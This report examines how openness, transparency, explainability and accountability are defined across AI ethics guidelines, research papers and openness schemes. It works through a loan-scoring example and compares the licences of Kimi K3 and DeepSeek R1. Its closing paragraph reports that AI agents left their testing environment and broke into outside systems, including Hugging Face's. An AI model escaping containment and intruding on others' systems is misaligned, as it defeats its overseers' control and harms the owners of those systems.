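# How AI ethics terms such as openness, transparency and explainability are interpreted and applied in practice

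## What do openness, transparency, explainability and accountability mean?

Openness, transparency, explainability and accountability are qualities that ethics guidelines, laws and company policies call for in artificial intelligence (AI) systems and in the people who build and run them. Much of the demand comes from how modern AI works. In machine learning, developers run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights, or parameters) until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, rather than writing the decision rules themselves. A model may have millions of these numbers, and even a specialist can learn little from reading them about why one person scored high and another low, which is why people call such a model a black box.

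A person adversely affected by an opaque AI system may want to obtain the model (openness), learn how a bank or hospital uses it (transparency), find out the reason for a particular decision (explainability), or hold someone responsible for a mistake (accountability). The terms correspond only roughly to these aims, and writers on AI use them so loosely that the correspondence is often hard to see.

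There is no agreed set of definitions for these four terms. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of research on explaining models, includes a glossary of "provisional working definitions" because researchers use the main terms interchangeably. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, also notes that some authors separate interpretability from explainability while others treat them as one. The International Organization for Standardization has published a taxonomy of the information that transparency may call for (ISO, 2025), but it does not cover openness, explainability or accountability.

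The definitions below are therefore a choice. Each word keeps the same sense from here on, and other writers use the same words differently.

| Term | Working definition |
|---|---|
| Openness | Outsiders can obtain, use, study, change or take part in making an AI system or its parts. |
| Transparency | Relevant information about a system, its making or its use is available to a given audience in a form it can understand. |
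| Explainability | Someone can get an understandable account of how or why a system produced an output. |
| Interpretability | People can follow how a model works from the model itself. |
| Explicability | A principle in some guidelines that joins "how does it work?" with "who is responsible for how it works?" |
| Accountability | An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. |

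There are many kinds of openness, and Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, see no clear consensus on what the word means for AI. The definition of transparency includes understanding as well as disclosure. For example, customers may learn nothing from a bank that publishes ten thousand pages of raw logs. Workshop participants proposed a similar definition in results published by the AI Standards Hub, but noted that others include only disclosure.

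Explainability and interpretability are harder to keep apart. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper for organisations, links interpretability to how a model functions internally and explainability to why it made a particular decision. Of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 similarly took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, whatever the output. But in a draft taxonomy of AI risk, the US standards agency NIST (2021) nearly reversed the two meanings, so readers can't safely apply one document's definitions to another. NIST used explainability for whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability for whether the output helps them make a meaningful decision.

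Unlike the other terms, explicability was coined to cover both intelligibility and accountability. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) adds it to four principles from medical ethics. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British public sector, uses the word more narrowly, for the ability to make explicit what a model's result means.

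### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula, counting both amounts in thousands:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt

The bank lends only to people who score at least 10. One applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. The income adds 20 points and the debt takes away 12, so the score is 8 and the bank refuses the loan.

The applicant is 2 points short. Each thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.8 points, so cutting the debt to 12.5 would give 20 − 10 = 10. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.5 points, so raising income to 44 would give 22 − 12 = 10. An income of 42 with a debt of 13.75 would also work. Suppose the bank's refusal letter gives only the score, the pass mark and the first two options.

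That letter explains the decision by giving what *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) calls a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the facts would have had to differ for the result to change. The paper proposes such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their circumstances to get a better result next time.

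Even this small case has no single best explanation. Cutting the debt takes less money (2.5 thousand against 4 thousand) but is a larger proportional change (about 17% against 10%). Which is easier depends on the applicant. Rudin (2018) makes this point against relying on counterfactuals for loans in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The useful explanation gives the change the applicant would find easiest, and the bank usually doesn't know which one that is.

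The bank has provided explainability and could truthfully advertise it, but its letter leaves gaps in transparency. It does not identify who chose 10 as the pass mark, or what data the bank used to set the weights at 0.5 and 0.8. The system is also not open, because the applicant cannot run the model on a friend's figures, or change a weight and see who would then qualify. Nor does the letter address accountability, since it names nobody who must answer for the decision.

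A system can also be open without being explained. Suppose the bank lets anyone download and reuse its weights and pass mark, but its rejection letters contain only the word "declined". If the model has only two weights, it is interpretable, and an applicant can work out the reason by hand. If it has millions, the applicant can have a copy of the model and still not know why it led to a refusal. Openness therefore leads to an explanation only when the model is simple enough to follow, or when someone has the tools and skill to probe it. *When Openness Fails* (2025) argues more generally that the properties of a release, such as its licence and the parts it includes, do not guarantee the actions or effects that people expect from openness.

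A bank can keep its model secret and still send applicants good explanations of its decisions. Wachter and colleagues saw this as an advantage of their method, counterfactual explanation, because it protects trade secrets. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) shows how the method works for credit. A separate program changes the model's inputs and checks the outputs until it finds a small change that turns a refusal into an approval. The program needs no access to the model's inner workings.

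A model as simple as this one is harder to keep secret than it seems. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12.5 lands exactly on the pass mark, as does one with an income of 44 and a debt of 15. Anyone who knows that the bank uses a weighted sum can draw a line through those two points and predict the decision for every other applicant. Two points from a large, irregular model reveal far less about it. The applicant also learns less from them, because a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision, may not match what the model computed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that such explanations can lead to overconfidence.

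Finally, suppose the bank documents everything in plain language, including the data, the tests and the minutes of the meeting that set the pass mark. The applicant reads it and finds that the debt record is out of date. The true figure is 12, which gives a score of 20 − 9.6 = 10.4 and should have meant a loan. The applicant writes to the bank. The bank is transparent, but it is not accountable to the applicant for the error, because nobody there has a duty to reply, no outside body will hear the complaint, and the bank faces no consequences for ignoring the letter.

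### Accountability as a relationship

The definition of accountability used here comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a public administration scholar who was writing about European institutions rather than software. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum is whoever receives that account, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum must be able to question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

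Each part excludes something that people commonly call accountability. A press release is not addressed to a particular forum. A report that the actor was free to withhold involves no obligation, although Bovens allows that the obligation may be informal or self-imposed. A presentation without questions involves no exchange with the forum.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some consider reporting and debate enough, but Bovens holds that being held to account differs from merely providing information because consequences are possible, even if nobody imposes them. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums can also reward, and because an ombudsman without formal power to punish may still secure redress. The consequences don't have to come from the forum itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it.

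In the loan case, the bank could be the actor and a financial ombudsman the forum. The conduct would include relying on an old debt record and choosing 10 as the pass mark, and the consequence might be an order to reconsider the application. The formula can produce a score, and a program can attach reasons to it, but the formula cannot be the actor because it has no conduct to justify and consequences cannot harm it. Leslie similarly says that statistical models are not responsible in the morally relevant sense, so people have to answer for decisions made with them.

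It is hard to decide who should be held accountable when one team cleaned the data, another trained the model, a risk committee set the pass mark, and a clerk sent the letter. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes several ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the group, or judge each person by what they did. The last approach is the fairest, but it depends on records of who did what.

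Transparency can support accountability by giving the forum information. Bovens calls openness in government a prerequisite for accountability, but says that transparency "is not enough", since it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) relates the AI terms in a similar way, treating explainability as part of transparency and transparency as contributing to accountability. The information does not always have to be public. A court could inspect the bank's formula in confidence and rule against the bank, holding it accountable for a model the public has never seen.

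People also use "accountable" more loosely to mean behaving well. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this "accountability as a virtue" and the actor-forum relationship "accountability as a mechanism". A lender can have the virtue without the mechanism if it treats applicants fairly with no forum watching, or it can be strictly supervised and still be careless. Assessing accountability as a virtue means looking for bad behaviour, while assessing it as a mechanism means looking for gaps in the arrangements for scrutiny.

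Accountability as a virtue is difficult to assess because people disagree about what good behaviour requires, and the standard varies with the role and the period. The word is also attractive as a label. Bovens cites a survey by the political scientist Melvin Dubnick of bills proposed to the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had "accountability" in the title, but the word hardly appeared in the text of most of them.

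O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) argue that the narrower account, with its focus on a forum, leaves out other settings in which people answer to one another, including everyday exchanges at ground level. The objection has some force for software teams, where much of the explaining happens between colleagues without a formal body. Still, Bovens's forum can be as ordinary as a manager, and the narrow sense is easier to apply in practice. An investigator can find out whether the bank had to answer, to whom, and what could have followed, but would have to decide what makes a lender virtuous before judging whether the bank was "accountable" in that broader sense.

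### Ambiguity, vagueness and conflation

Suppose the bank's policy contains the sentence "Our lending will be transparent." It can go wrong in three ways.

The sentence is ambiguous. One employee takes it as a promise to publish the formula, and another takes it as a promise to tell applicants why the bank refused them. Both can be clear about what they mean and still misunderstand each other. "Accountability" is similarly ambiguous because it can refer to a virtue or a mechanism.

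A term is vague when its limits are unclear, and it can remain vague even after everyone has agreed on its meaning. For example, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, also has a definition of open source AI. It requires developers to release "sufficiently detailed information" about their training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The kind of information required is clear, and the definition lists items such as the data's origin and the methods for filtering it. But it is unclear how skilled the person must be and how similar the system must be, so two honest assessors could disagree about the same release.

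Conflation means treating distinct concepts as one, so that people count satisfying one as satisfying the others. Bovens found that the European Commission used "accountability" as a synonym for transparency and equated it with participation. A compliance officer at the bank would be conflating concepts if they marked accountability as satisfied because every refused applicant gets a letter with reasons. The applicant with the outdated debt record would still have nobody to complain to.

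Ambiguous words make conflation easier, but a broad word need not cause it. Leslie deliberately gives "transparency" two senses, one about understanding a model's behaviour and one about justifying the way people designed and used it. The guide then sets separate tasks for explaining an outcome, justifying that outcome and justifying the process behind it, so a team that has done one can see that the others remain. "Explicability" can also be used without conflation if its two questions are answered separately. Precise definitions don't guarantee that people will keep the concepts separate. The compliance officer could still tick the wrong box even if the bank printed all six definitions from the table on the first page of its policy.

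## How do ethics guidelines and research papers use the terms?

AI ethics guidelines are documents in which governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups set out how people should build and use AI. They are not legally binding. Organisations published so many in the late 2010s that researchers began to review them in bulk, and many of the claims that guidelines agree on transparency come from those reviews.

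Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena at ETH Zurich published the best-known review of AI ethics guidelines in 2019. They found 84 documents through link lists, web searches and the references of documents they already had. Companies issued 19 of these and government agencies 18, and 34 came from the US or the UK. Transparency was the most common of the eleven principles they identified, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still starts its discussion of ethical principles from this review.

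The reviewers sorted related words into groups, and the transparency group behind the figure of 73 included explainability, explicability, interpretability, understandability, communication and disclosure. A guideline that asked only for interpretable models would count towards the 73. The figure is good evidence that most issuers wanted people to be able to find out or understand something about AI, but it doesn't show how many wanted any particular thing, such as disclosure.

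The reviewers found less agreement in what the documents asked for. Issuers differed over what transparency meant, why it mattered, where it applied and how to achieve it. Some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose how they used data, the system's limits, who was responsible for it, or how much money they had invested in AI. Most issuers presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, and a few tied it to democratic participation. The reviewers counted responsibility and accountability together and found them in 60 documents, but issuers rarely defined either word.

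Ienca and Vayena repeated this analysis with 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) and also found that issuers agreed on generic principles but disagreed sharply about what to do in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* links this gap to Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 criticism of AI principles.

Reviewers don't agree on the list of principles. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) summarises reviews of 36, 70 and 200 documents. The review of 36 identified eight themes, including one that combines transparency with explainability and a separate one for accountability. The review of 200 identified 17 principles. The counts differ partly because the samples differ, and partly because reviewers have to decide which words belong together before they can count.

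The meaning of "transparency" also varies within one institution's texts. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted 127 mentions of transparency in the EU's ethics guidelines and its AI Act, of which 50 were about technical transparency, 42 about explainability and 35 about disclosing how decisions are made. No single sense accounts for even half of the mentions, though the split is rough because the borders between the categories are a matter of judgement.

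### Public, expert and private guidelines

Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, were less interested in what guidelines had in common than in who left what out. They analysed 40 English-language guidelines from 2016 to 2019 and, unlike the 2019 review, counted transparency and explainability separately. They give percentages, which correspond to these numbers of documents:

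| Principle | Public bodies (14) | Expert bodies (14) | Private bodies (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Intelligibility | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Contestability | 7 | 8 | 1 |

(The paper gives two totals for transparency, 97.5% and 95%. The group figures add up to 38 of 40, which is 95%.)

Nearly all the documents mention transparency, but at least five of the 12 private guidelines mention it without mentioning explainability. The private guidelines hardly mention contestability, which means that people can challenge a decision.

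Rudschies and colleagues suspect self-interest, because private issuers favour principles that the law already requires or that engineers know how to satisfy. They suggest that companies may not want to restrain themselves further. This fits contestability better than explainability, since engineers have plenty of methods for producing explanations. Some of the gap also arises because private guidelines tend to be short and to list fewer principles of every kind. A company that writes only "transparency" may also have meant the word to include explanations, as many authors do, and counting words can't show which of these reasons applies.

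*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares 26 texts on AI ethics with ten model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model to describe its uses, performance and limits. Nearly all of the texts call for explainability, but none of the cards addresses it. All ten cards do describe the quality of the data, the training or the test results.

The sample is small, and 25 of the 26 texts are research papers (including the 2019 review) rather than guidelines. Still, the comparison shows that a demand can appear in almost every text and yet be missing from the place where a user would look for it. Puhlfürß and colleagues also ran into the vocabulary problem. They had to interpret what the texts meant in order to group the requirements, because the texts organised their principles in overlapping and sometimes contradictory ways.

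### Which term contains which?

Many authors try to bring order to the terms by placing one inside another. Unfortunately, they don't place them the same way round.

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* treats explainability as part of transparency and describes two other arrangements. The European Commission's expert group on AI also puts explainability under transparency, but adds traceability (being able to find out where a result came from) and communication with the people concerned. Waltl and Vogl (2018) instead make transparency and interpretability subcategories of explainability.

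Papers still disagree about which of these terms includes the others. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls interpretability and explainability the two critical components of transparency, while *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), on explainable AI in education, lists transparency and interpretability among the concepts that explainability includes. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton makes interpretability the broadest term, with transparency and post hoc explanation as the two ways to achieve it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats transparency and explainability as separate but complementary. In that paper, transparency concerns how people design, train and deploy a system, and explainability gives users reasons they can act on.

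Openness gets the same treatment. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, lists it as a heading under transparency.

| Widest term | What it contains | Who arranges the terms this way |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explainability and interpretability | *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*; *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* |
| Transparency | Explainability, traceability and communication | EU expert group |
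| Transparency | Openness, among other things | *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* |
| Explainability | Transparency and interpretability | Waltl and Vogl; *Systematic Literature Review* |
| Interpretability | Transparency and post hoc explanation | Lipton |
| None | Transparency and explainability stand side by side | *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* |

The bank in the earlier example sends refused loan applicants a letter with reasons, but tells them nothing about its data or who chose the pass mark. Under the EU expert group's guidelines, the bank would have provided explainability but not yet transparency. Waltl and Vogl treat transparency as part of explainability, so under their definition the letter may not be enough for explainability. An order to "make the system explainable" therefore requires more under their definition than under the guidelines, and its wording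 doesn't show which meaning applies.

Lipton's arrangement can cause a different confusion, because it counts post hoc explanations as a form of interpretability. A bank could attach post hoc reasons to each refusal made by a black-box model and call the system interpretable in Lipton's sense. The same system would not be interpretable under the definition used here, which requires that people be able to follow the model itself.

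Calling explainability "part of" transparency can mean that it is one of several components transparency requires, or that it is one kind of transparency. The bank with the letter is already transparent if explainability is a kind, but not if it is only a component. The 2019 review effectively treated it as a kind, since a guideline that mentioned explainability scored for transparency. A reader who combines that count with the EU expert group's structure, which treats explainability as a component, will wrongly think that 73 documents asked for every component of transparency.

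*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* treats interpretability and explainability as components of transparency. It defines transparency as something that people without technical training can understand, but its definitions of the two components require only that experts in the relevant domain understand. A system could therefore be both interpretable and explainable without being transparent.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* asks an organisation to practise openness by communicating what its system is for, how it may affect people, and whether an AI system is monitoring them. A company could do all of this without letting outsiders download, study or change anything. In open-source software, openness mainly refers to that kind of access.

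A paper can also cite a source for a term but use the term differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of AI that analyses tissue samples, finds that researchers use interpretability, explainability and transparency inconsistently. It carefully defines seven terms, giving each its own question, example and test. It treats transparency as a property of the whole system and its governance, and cites Lipton and regulators for this, but Lipton uses the term for a property of the model and the algorithm that trains it.

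*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* says that these differences matter only as a sign that nobody agrees on the meanings. That is fair as long as a reader uses only one text and its author sticks to the definitions. The differences cause problems when someone checks a demand from one text against a definition from another, as is common when writing a company policy.

### What research papers leave undefined

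Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The share that included a study with users was also 11%, though these were not necessarily the same papers.

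The 11% is approximate. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and disagreed with three, an error rate of 12%, which is large relative to a share of 11%. Even if the true share were twice as high, more than three quarters of the papers would lack a formal definition. The count covers only formal definitions, and a paper without one can still explain its aim clearly in ordinary words.

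Moshkovitz and colleagues address the objection that deep learning methods worked long before anyone had a good theory of them. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because predictions on shared tests got better. Explainability has no such measure. In the loan letter example, if two methods give an applicant different reasons, we can't tell which method is better until someone says whether the reasons should match the model's calculation, help the applicant get a loan, or do both.

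Part of the confusion comes from the number of disciplines involved. Zhong observes that authors often distinguish interpretability from explainability based on their own field's intuitions rather than a shared theory. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* reviewed the literature and found that even the papers that distinguish the two terms disagree on how they differ. It dropped the distinction and used only "explainability".

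Research papers treat ethical terms less carefully than technical ones. For *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research*, Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta (2024) searched for papers that mentioned both explainable AI and ethics. They found 410, kept the 77 that dealt with the connection between the two, and graded each from A (a passing mention of ethics) to E (ethical analysis built into the design of a tool). They gave 29 papers an A, 21 a B, 12 a C, 9 a D and 6 an E. In the A papers, ethics typically appeared in the abstract or introduction as a reason for the work and was not discussed again. The B papers named principles such as transparency, accountability or fairness but didn't set out how to apply them.

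The grades are only indirect evidence of how the terms are used, because they measure how deeply a paper discusses ethics. An engineer could use "explainability" consistently throughout a paper and still get an A. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the conflation of explainability with transparency can come from designers who lack ethical training or from researchers who use ethical language for show, but they did not test either explanation. Papers relate the terms to each other in many different ways, so some authors may simply have learned them from different papers.

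### Emergency healthcare

In emergency medicine, loose use of these terms could plausibly affect a patient's treatment. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers on AI in settings such as triage, ambulance services and intensive care. Of these, 29 raised transparency, explainability, interpretability or explicability, and this group of concepts tied with benefits and harms as the most common theme.

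Lim and colleagues point out that technical authors use the four terms for different properties, but they found that the authors in their sample did not clearly distinguish them. They attribute this to the authors' shared central concern with whether practitioners and patients can understand well enough how decisions are made. The reviewers' own labels also overlap. They tagged 16 of the 29 papers "explainability/interpretability", seven with explainability alone, five with both explainability and transparency, and one with interpretability alone. One of their lists of the four terms mistakenly includes explainability twice and leaves out explicability.

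The review offers no sign that this usage harmed a patient, but it covers papers rather than hospitals and could hardly have found one. Its main criticism is that the papers discuss ethics superficially, which it attributes to authors trying to cover many issues at once, not to the vocabulary. A doctor who writes that "AI must be explainable" and a colleague who writes that "AI must be transparent" understand each other if both mean that staff should not have to follow a machine blindly.

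But what counts as "understand well enough" depends on who needs the explanation. Lim and colleagues argue that a doctor in an emergency may want only information that changes what to do next. Their example is a model that uses a patient's hair colour to help predict an outcome. The doctor can't act on that information, and it may be a distraction. An investigator who later checks the model for bias would need to know that it uses hair colour. A hospital that treats both needs as one demand for transparency could give the investigator too little information or the doctor too much.

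Few of the papers cover what a hospital should do if the more transparent system performs worse. One exception recommends naturally explainable techniques, such as regression models, where interpretability is otherwise impossible. Lim and colleagues think that some gains in performance would, in theory, be worth a loss of transparency. To apply that advice, a hospital has to know what it would be giving up. An interpretable model may be less accurate, while post hoc explanations let the hospital keep a more accurate black box but may not match what the model computed. A paper that uses "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms leaves unclear which of these options it recommends. The loose wording therefore probably did little harm to the papers as expressions of concern but made them less useful as advice.

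### Disputes about words and disputes about duties

Some of these disagreements would disappear if everyone replaced the disputed word with a statement of who must do what for whom. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* and Waltl and Vogl put explainability and transparency in opposite orders, but both are compatible with requiring the bank to provide the same letter, records and description of its data. A shared glossary would end this verbal disagreement without anyone gaining or losing anything.

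Other disagreements remain when "transparency" is replaced with a description of each proposal. In the 2019 review, some issuers wanted developers to publish source code and others wanted explanations in non-technical language. Source code helps a programmer inspect the system, but does little for an applicant who wants to know about one refusal. Data protection authorities and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while those proposing technical solutions were mostly companies. With a technical solution, the company may be the only one to examine its work, whereas an audit brings in an outsider.

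Eight of the 14 expert guidelines in Rudschies and colleagues' sample mention contestability, but only one of the 12 private ones does. A better definition of explainability would not give an applicant the right to challenge a bank's refusal. Someone has to decide that the bank owes the applicant a hearing, and the bank may have reasons to resist.

Rudschies and colleagues propose that the different groups clarify what they mean and then debate the principles on moral grounds, setting aside their own interests. Clarifying is the easier step, and it would at least show where two organisations have endorsed the same word but promised different things. The debate would require companies to argue against their own commercial interests, and the paper gives little reason to expect that they would.

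The sharpest disagreement in the 2019 review was over accountability. Some issuers of guidelines held that only humans can ultimately be responsible for what a technology does, while another suggested holding AI accountable much as a person would be. They disagreed about whether a person must always answer for the harm, not about what the word means.

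## What do people mean when they call an AI system open?

The word "open" came to AI from software. A company that publishes a program's source code under an open source licence lets anyone run, study, change and share the program. Nearly everything that matters about the program is in its code, so people can usually tell whether it is open by checking the licence. An AI model has more parts, including its weights, the training data, the training code and the code that runs the finished model. A developer can publish some of these and keep the rest secret, and people call many different combinations "open".

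### Properties, actions and effects

In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo looked beyond software for meanings of "openness". They started with 224,123 records of academic publications and sorted them into 80 topics using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. From these topics they drew 98 concepts of openness, which they analysed by hand and grouped under the themes of interactivity, freedom and inclusiveness.

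The bank that scores loan applications could be open in any of these senses. It offers freedom if it lets anyone copy and change its formula, interactivity if applicants can try different figures and send in corrections, and inclusiveness if borrowers help choose the pass mark, which they could do without the bank publishing anything. Arguments about open AI are mostly about freedom because their ideas come from open source software.

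The 98 concepts come from many disciplines, so people who write about AI don't necessarily use the word in 98 ways. Another team might also have split or merged the concepts differently. For AI, the more useful result is a distinction between ways of defining openness: by the properties of a release, such as its licence and the parts it includes; by the actions people can take, such as using, changing or sharing the system; or by the effects people hope for, such as transparency or greater autonomy for users.

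People get confused when they treat a property of a system as proof of an effect. Suppose a developer makes a model's weights available for download, and a minister announces that the public can now understand the model. People can have a copy of a large model without understanding it. Researchers can run experiments on the weights that would be impossible on a secret model, so the release does help some people learn about it. But the release doesn't show that anyone has learned anything, and the training data remains as obscure as before.

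Even when a model's properties permit an action, people may be unable to take it. *When Openness Fails*, by Paris and Shalaleh Rismani, gives the example of a model whose licence allows anyone to modify it. Modifying it means fine-tuning, or training it further on new examples, which takes more computing power than most people can afford. The cost depends partly on chip prices and export controls, which the developer doesn't set. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma similarly argue that a government that restricts sales of advanced chips can make a formally open model closed in practice to people abroad.

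Paris and Rismani also imagine an organisation that meets the formal requirements for openness. It builds a language model for a minority community's dialect and releases the weights, code, training data and documentation under a licence that lets anyone use, study, share and modify them. It hopes that local developers, teachers and civic institutions will adapt the model and gain more control over the technology they use.

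Several things could still go wrong. People may not know that "open source" means they can download the model and change it. AI developers may never hold their discussions in the community's dialect. Someone outside the community may own the training data and refuse to release later versions, or the speakers may be unable to remove their own data from it. Local institutions might adapt the model successfully, then find they can't maintain it without constant help from the organisation that made it.

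The scenario is fictional, so it can't show how often open releases fail in these ways, but there is some sign of the same gap in practice. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined what an AI system would need to be certified as a digital public good, a label for open technology that serves development. No AI system had earned the certification. The paper recommends one scheme for assessing openness and separate, periodic reports on outcomes before funders renew their support, so a funder would have to check the benefit as well as the licence.

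### Three schemes

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its definition of open source AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these actions possible, the developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and the "sufficiently detailed information" about training data mentioned earlier.

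Developers may therefore withhold some of the data, which is the most disputed part of the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they can legally pass on. They must say where to get data that is public and data that others can obtain or buy. They must also describe data that they can't share. For patients' records, the description must be detailed enough for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

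Critics want open source AI to require the release of all training data, arguing that anything less would compromise reproducibility, transparency and security. The Open Source Initiative answers that such a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data and rule it out in fields such as medicine. It adds that training data is not equivalent to source code, since people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use its training data.

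That last argument works better for modifying a model than for studying one. The OSI says that training data is important for studying modern systems, and studying is one of its four freedoms. A researcher can use a good description of a medical model's data to check whether it included enough elderly patients, but needs the records themselves to find any that are mislabelled.

White, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two matters that people often merge when they say "open". Completeness is about how many parts of a model's development the developer has released. Openness is about whether each part has a licence that lets people use, change and share it without restriction. The framework lists 17 parts, a few of them optional, and sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class above it in this table:

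| Class | Main parts the developer releases |
|---|---|
| III: Open Model | The model's architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data |
| II: Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data |
| I: Open Science | Also the training data, the code that prepared it, a full research paper, and weights saved partway through training |

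Under the licence rule, a release whose weights carry a restrictive licence gets no class, however much else the developer has published. White and colleagues seem to make an exception for raw training data in Class I, which they say can have any licence or none. Le Hors (2026) states the rule without exceptions in *MOT*, a presentation of the tool that applies the framework. The classes measure how complete an open release is, rather than its degree of openness.

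Volunteers for the Open Source Initiative (OSI) based their checklist on this framework, and the OSI describes its requirements as a bar laid over the framework's classes. The requirements don't match any single class. A release with only the Class III parts fails the OSI's definition because it lacks the training code. A Class II release can pass if the developer adds the code that prepared the data and describes the data well enough, but it can't reach Class I without the data itself.

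Nobel and colleagues think it a mistake to ask whether a system is open at all. They divide an AI system into eight components and place each on its own scale:

- computing power
- data
- source code
- weights
- system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model
- operational records and controls
- applications
- human labour

Proponents of "differential openness" consider the openness of each component of an AI system separately, and prefer the term "open spectrum AI" to "open source AI". Policymakers can then ask how opening each component would affect safety, innovation, democratic control or national security. Publishing safety records, for example, raises different issues from publishing weights that anyone can copy.

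The disadvantage is that a company can't use the scheme to find out whether it can honestly label a product "open source". Nobel and colleagues also include in their definition of openness how transparent a component's operation is and how many kinds of people contribute to it. Their definition therefore covers some of the effects that the Model Openness Framework excludes.

Their appendix applies part of the scheme to ten models, leaving out system prompts, applications and labour. Six of the models have downloadable weights. The developers of five of those six keep the training data and code private, while Nvidia released the training code and some of the data for Nemotron-4. None of the ten developers publishes continuing operational records. The appendix also lists the OSI's definition as requiring the training data under a permissive licence, which is stricter than the actual rule.

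The schemes can disagree even about a model whose makers published a great deal. BigScience, a research collaboration, released the language model BLOOM with a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. White and colleagues call BLOOM "source-available" rather than open because of that licence. The OSI's volunteers thought BLOOM would probably pass if BigScience changed the licence. But in *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon tell journalists they can call BLOOM open source AI as it is. They all know what BigScience released, but they disagree about whether a developer can forbid harmful uses and still call the model open.

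### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the licence requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This applies to businesses that offer models as a service and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds 20 million US dollars over any 12 months. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

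That clause settles two of the verdicts. The OSI requires that anyone can use a system without asking permission, so K3 isn't open source AI. Under the Model Openness Framework, K3 gets no class, and better documentation wouldn't change that. Nobel and colleagues would record the weights as public with a restricted licence, as they do for Meta's Llama 4, and then assess the next component.

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has a permissive licence for its weights, but it falls short for a different reason.

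| Scheme | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| OSI definition | Not open source: large hosting businesses need permission | Not open source: the training code is private |
| Model Openness Framework | No class: the licence on the weights is restrictive | Class III at best, if DeepSeek also released all the required documents under open licences |
| Nobel and colleagues | Weights public with a restricted licence; every other component needs its own rating | Weights and running code public with permissive licences; training data, training code and operational records private |

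R1 looks more open than K3 in this table, but the difference matters only to some people. A small charity that wants to adapt a model isn't subject to K3's clause, so the price of hardware will probably matter more to it than either licence. A large hosting business has good reason to care about the clause. R1's permissive licence is little help to a researcher who wants to know what texts DeepSeek used to train the model.

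Weights can be very useful without the training data. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI left their testing environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to the Institute of Global Politics' *Openness as Antidote*, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help analyse and contain the intrusion. Its staff needed a model they could use, but they did not need to understand how it was made.

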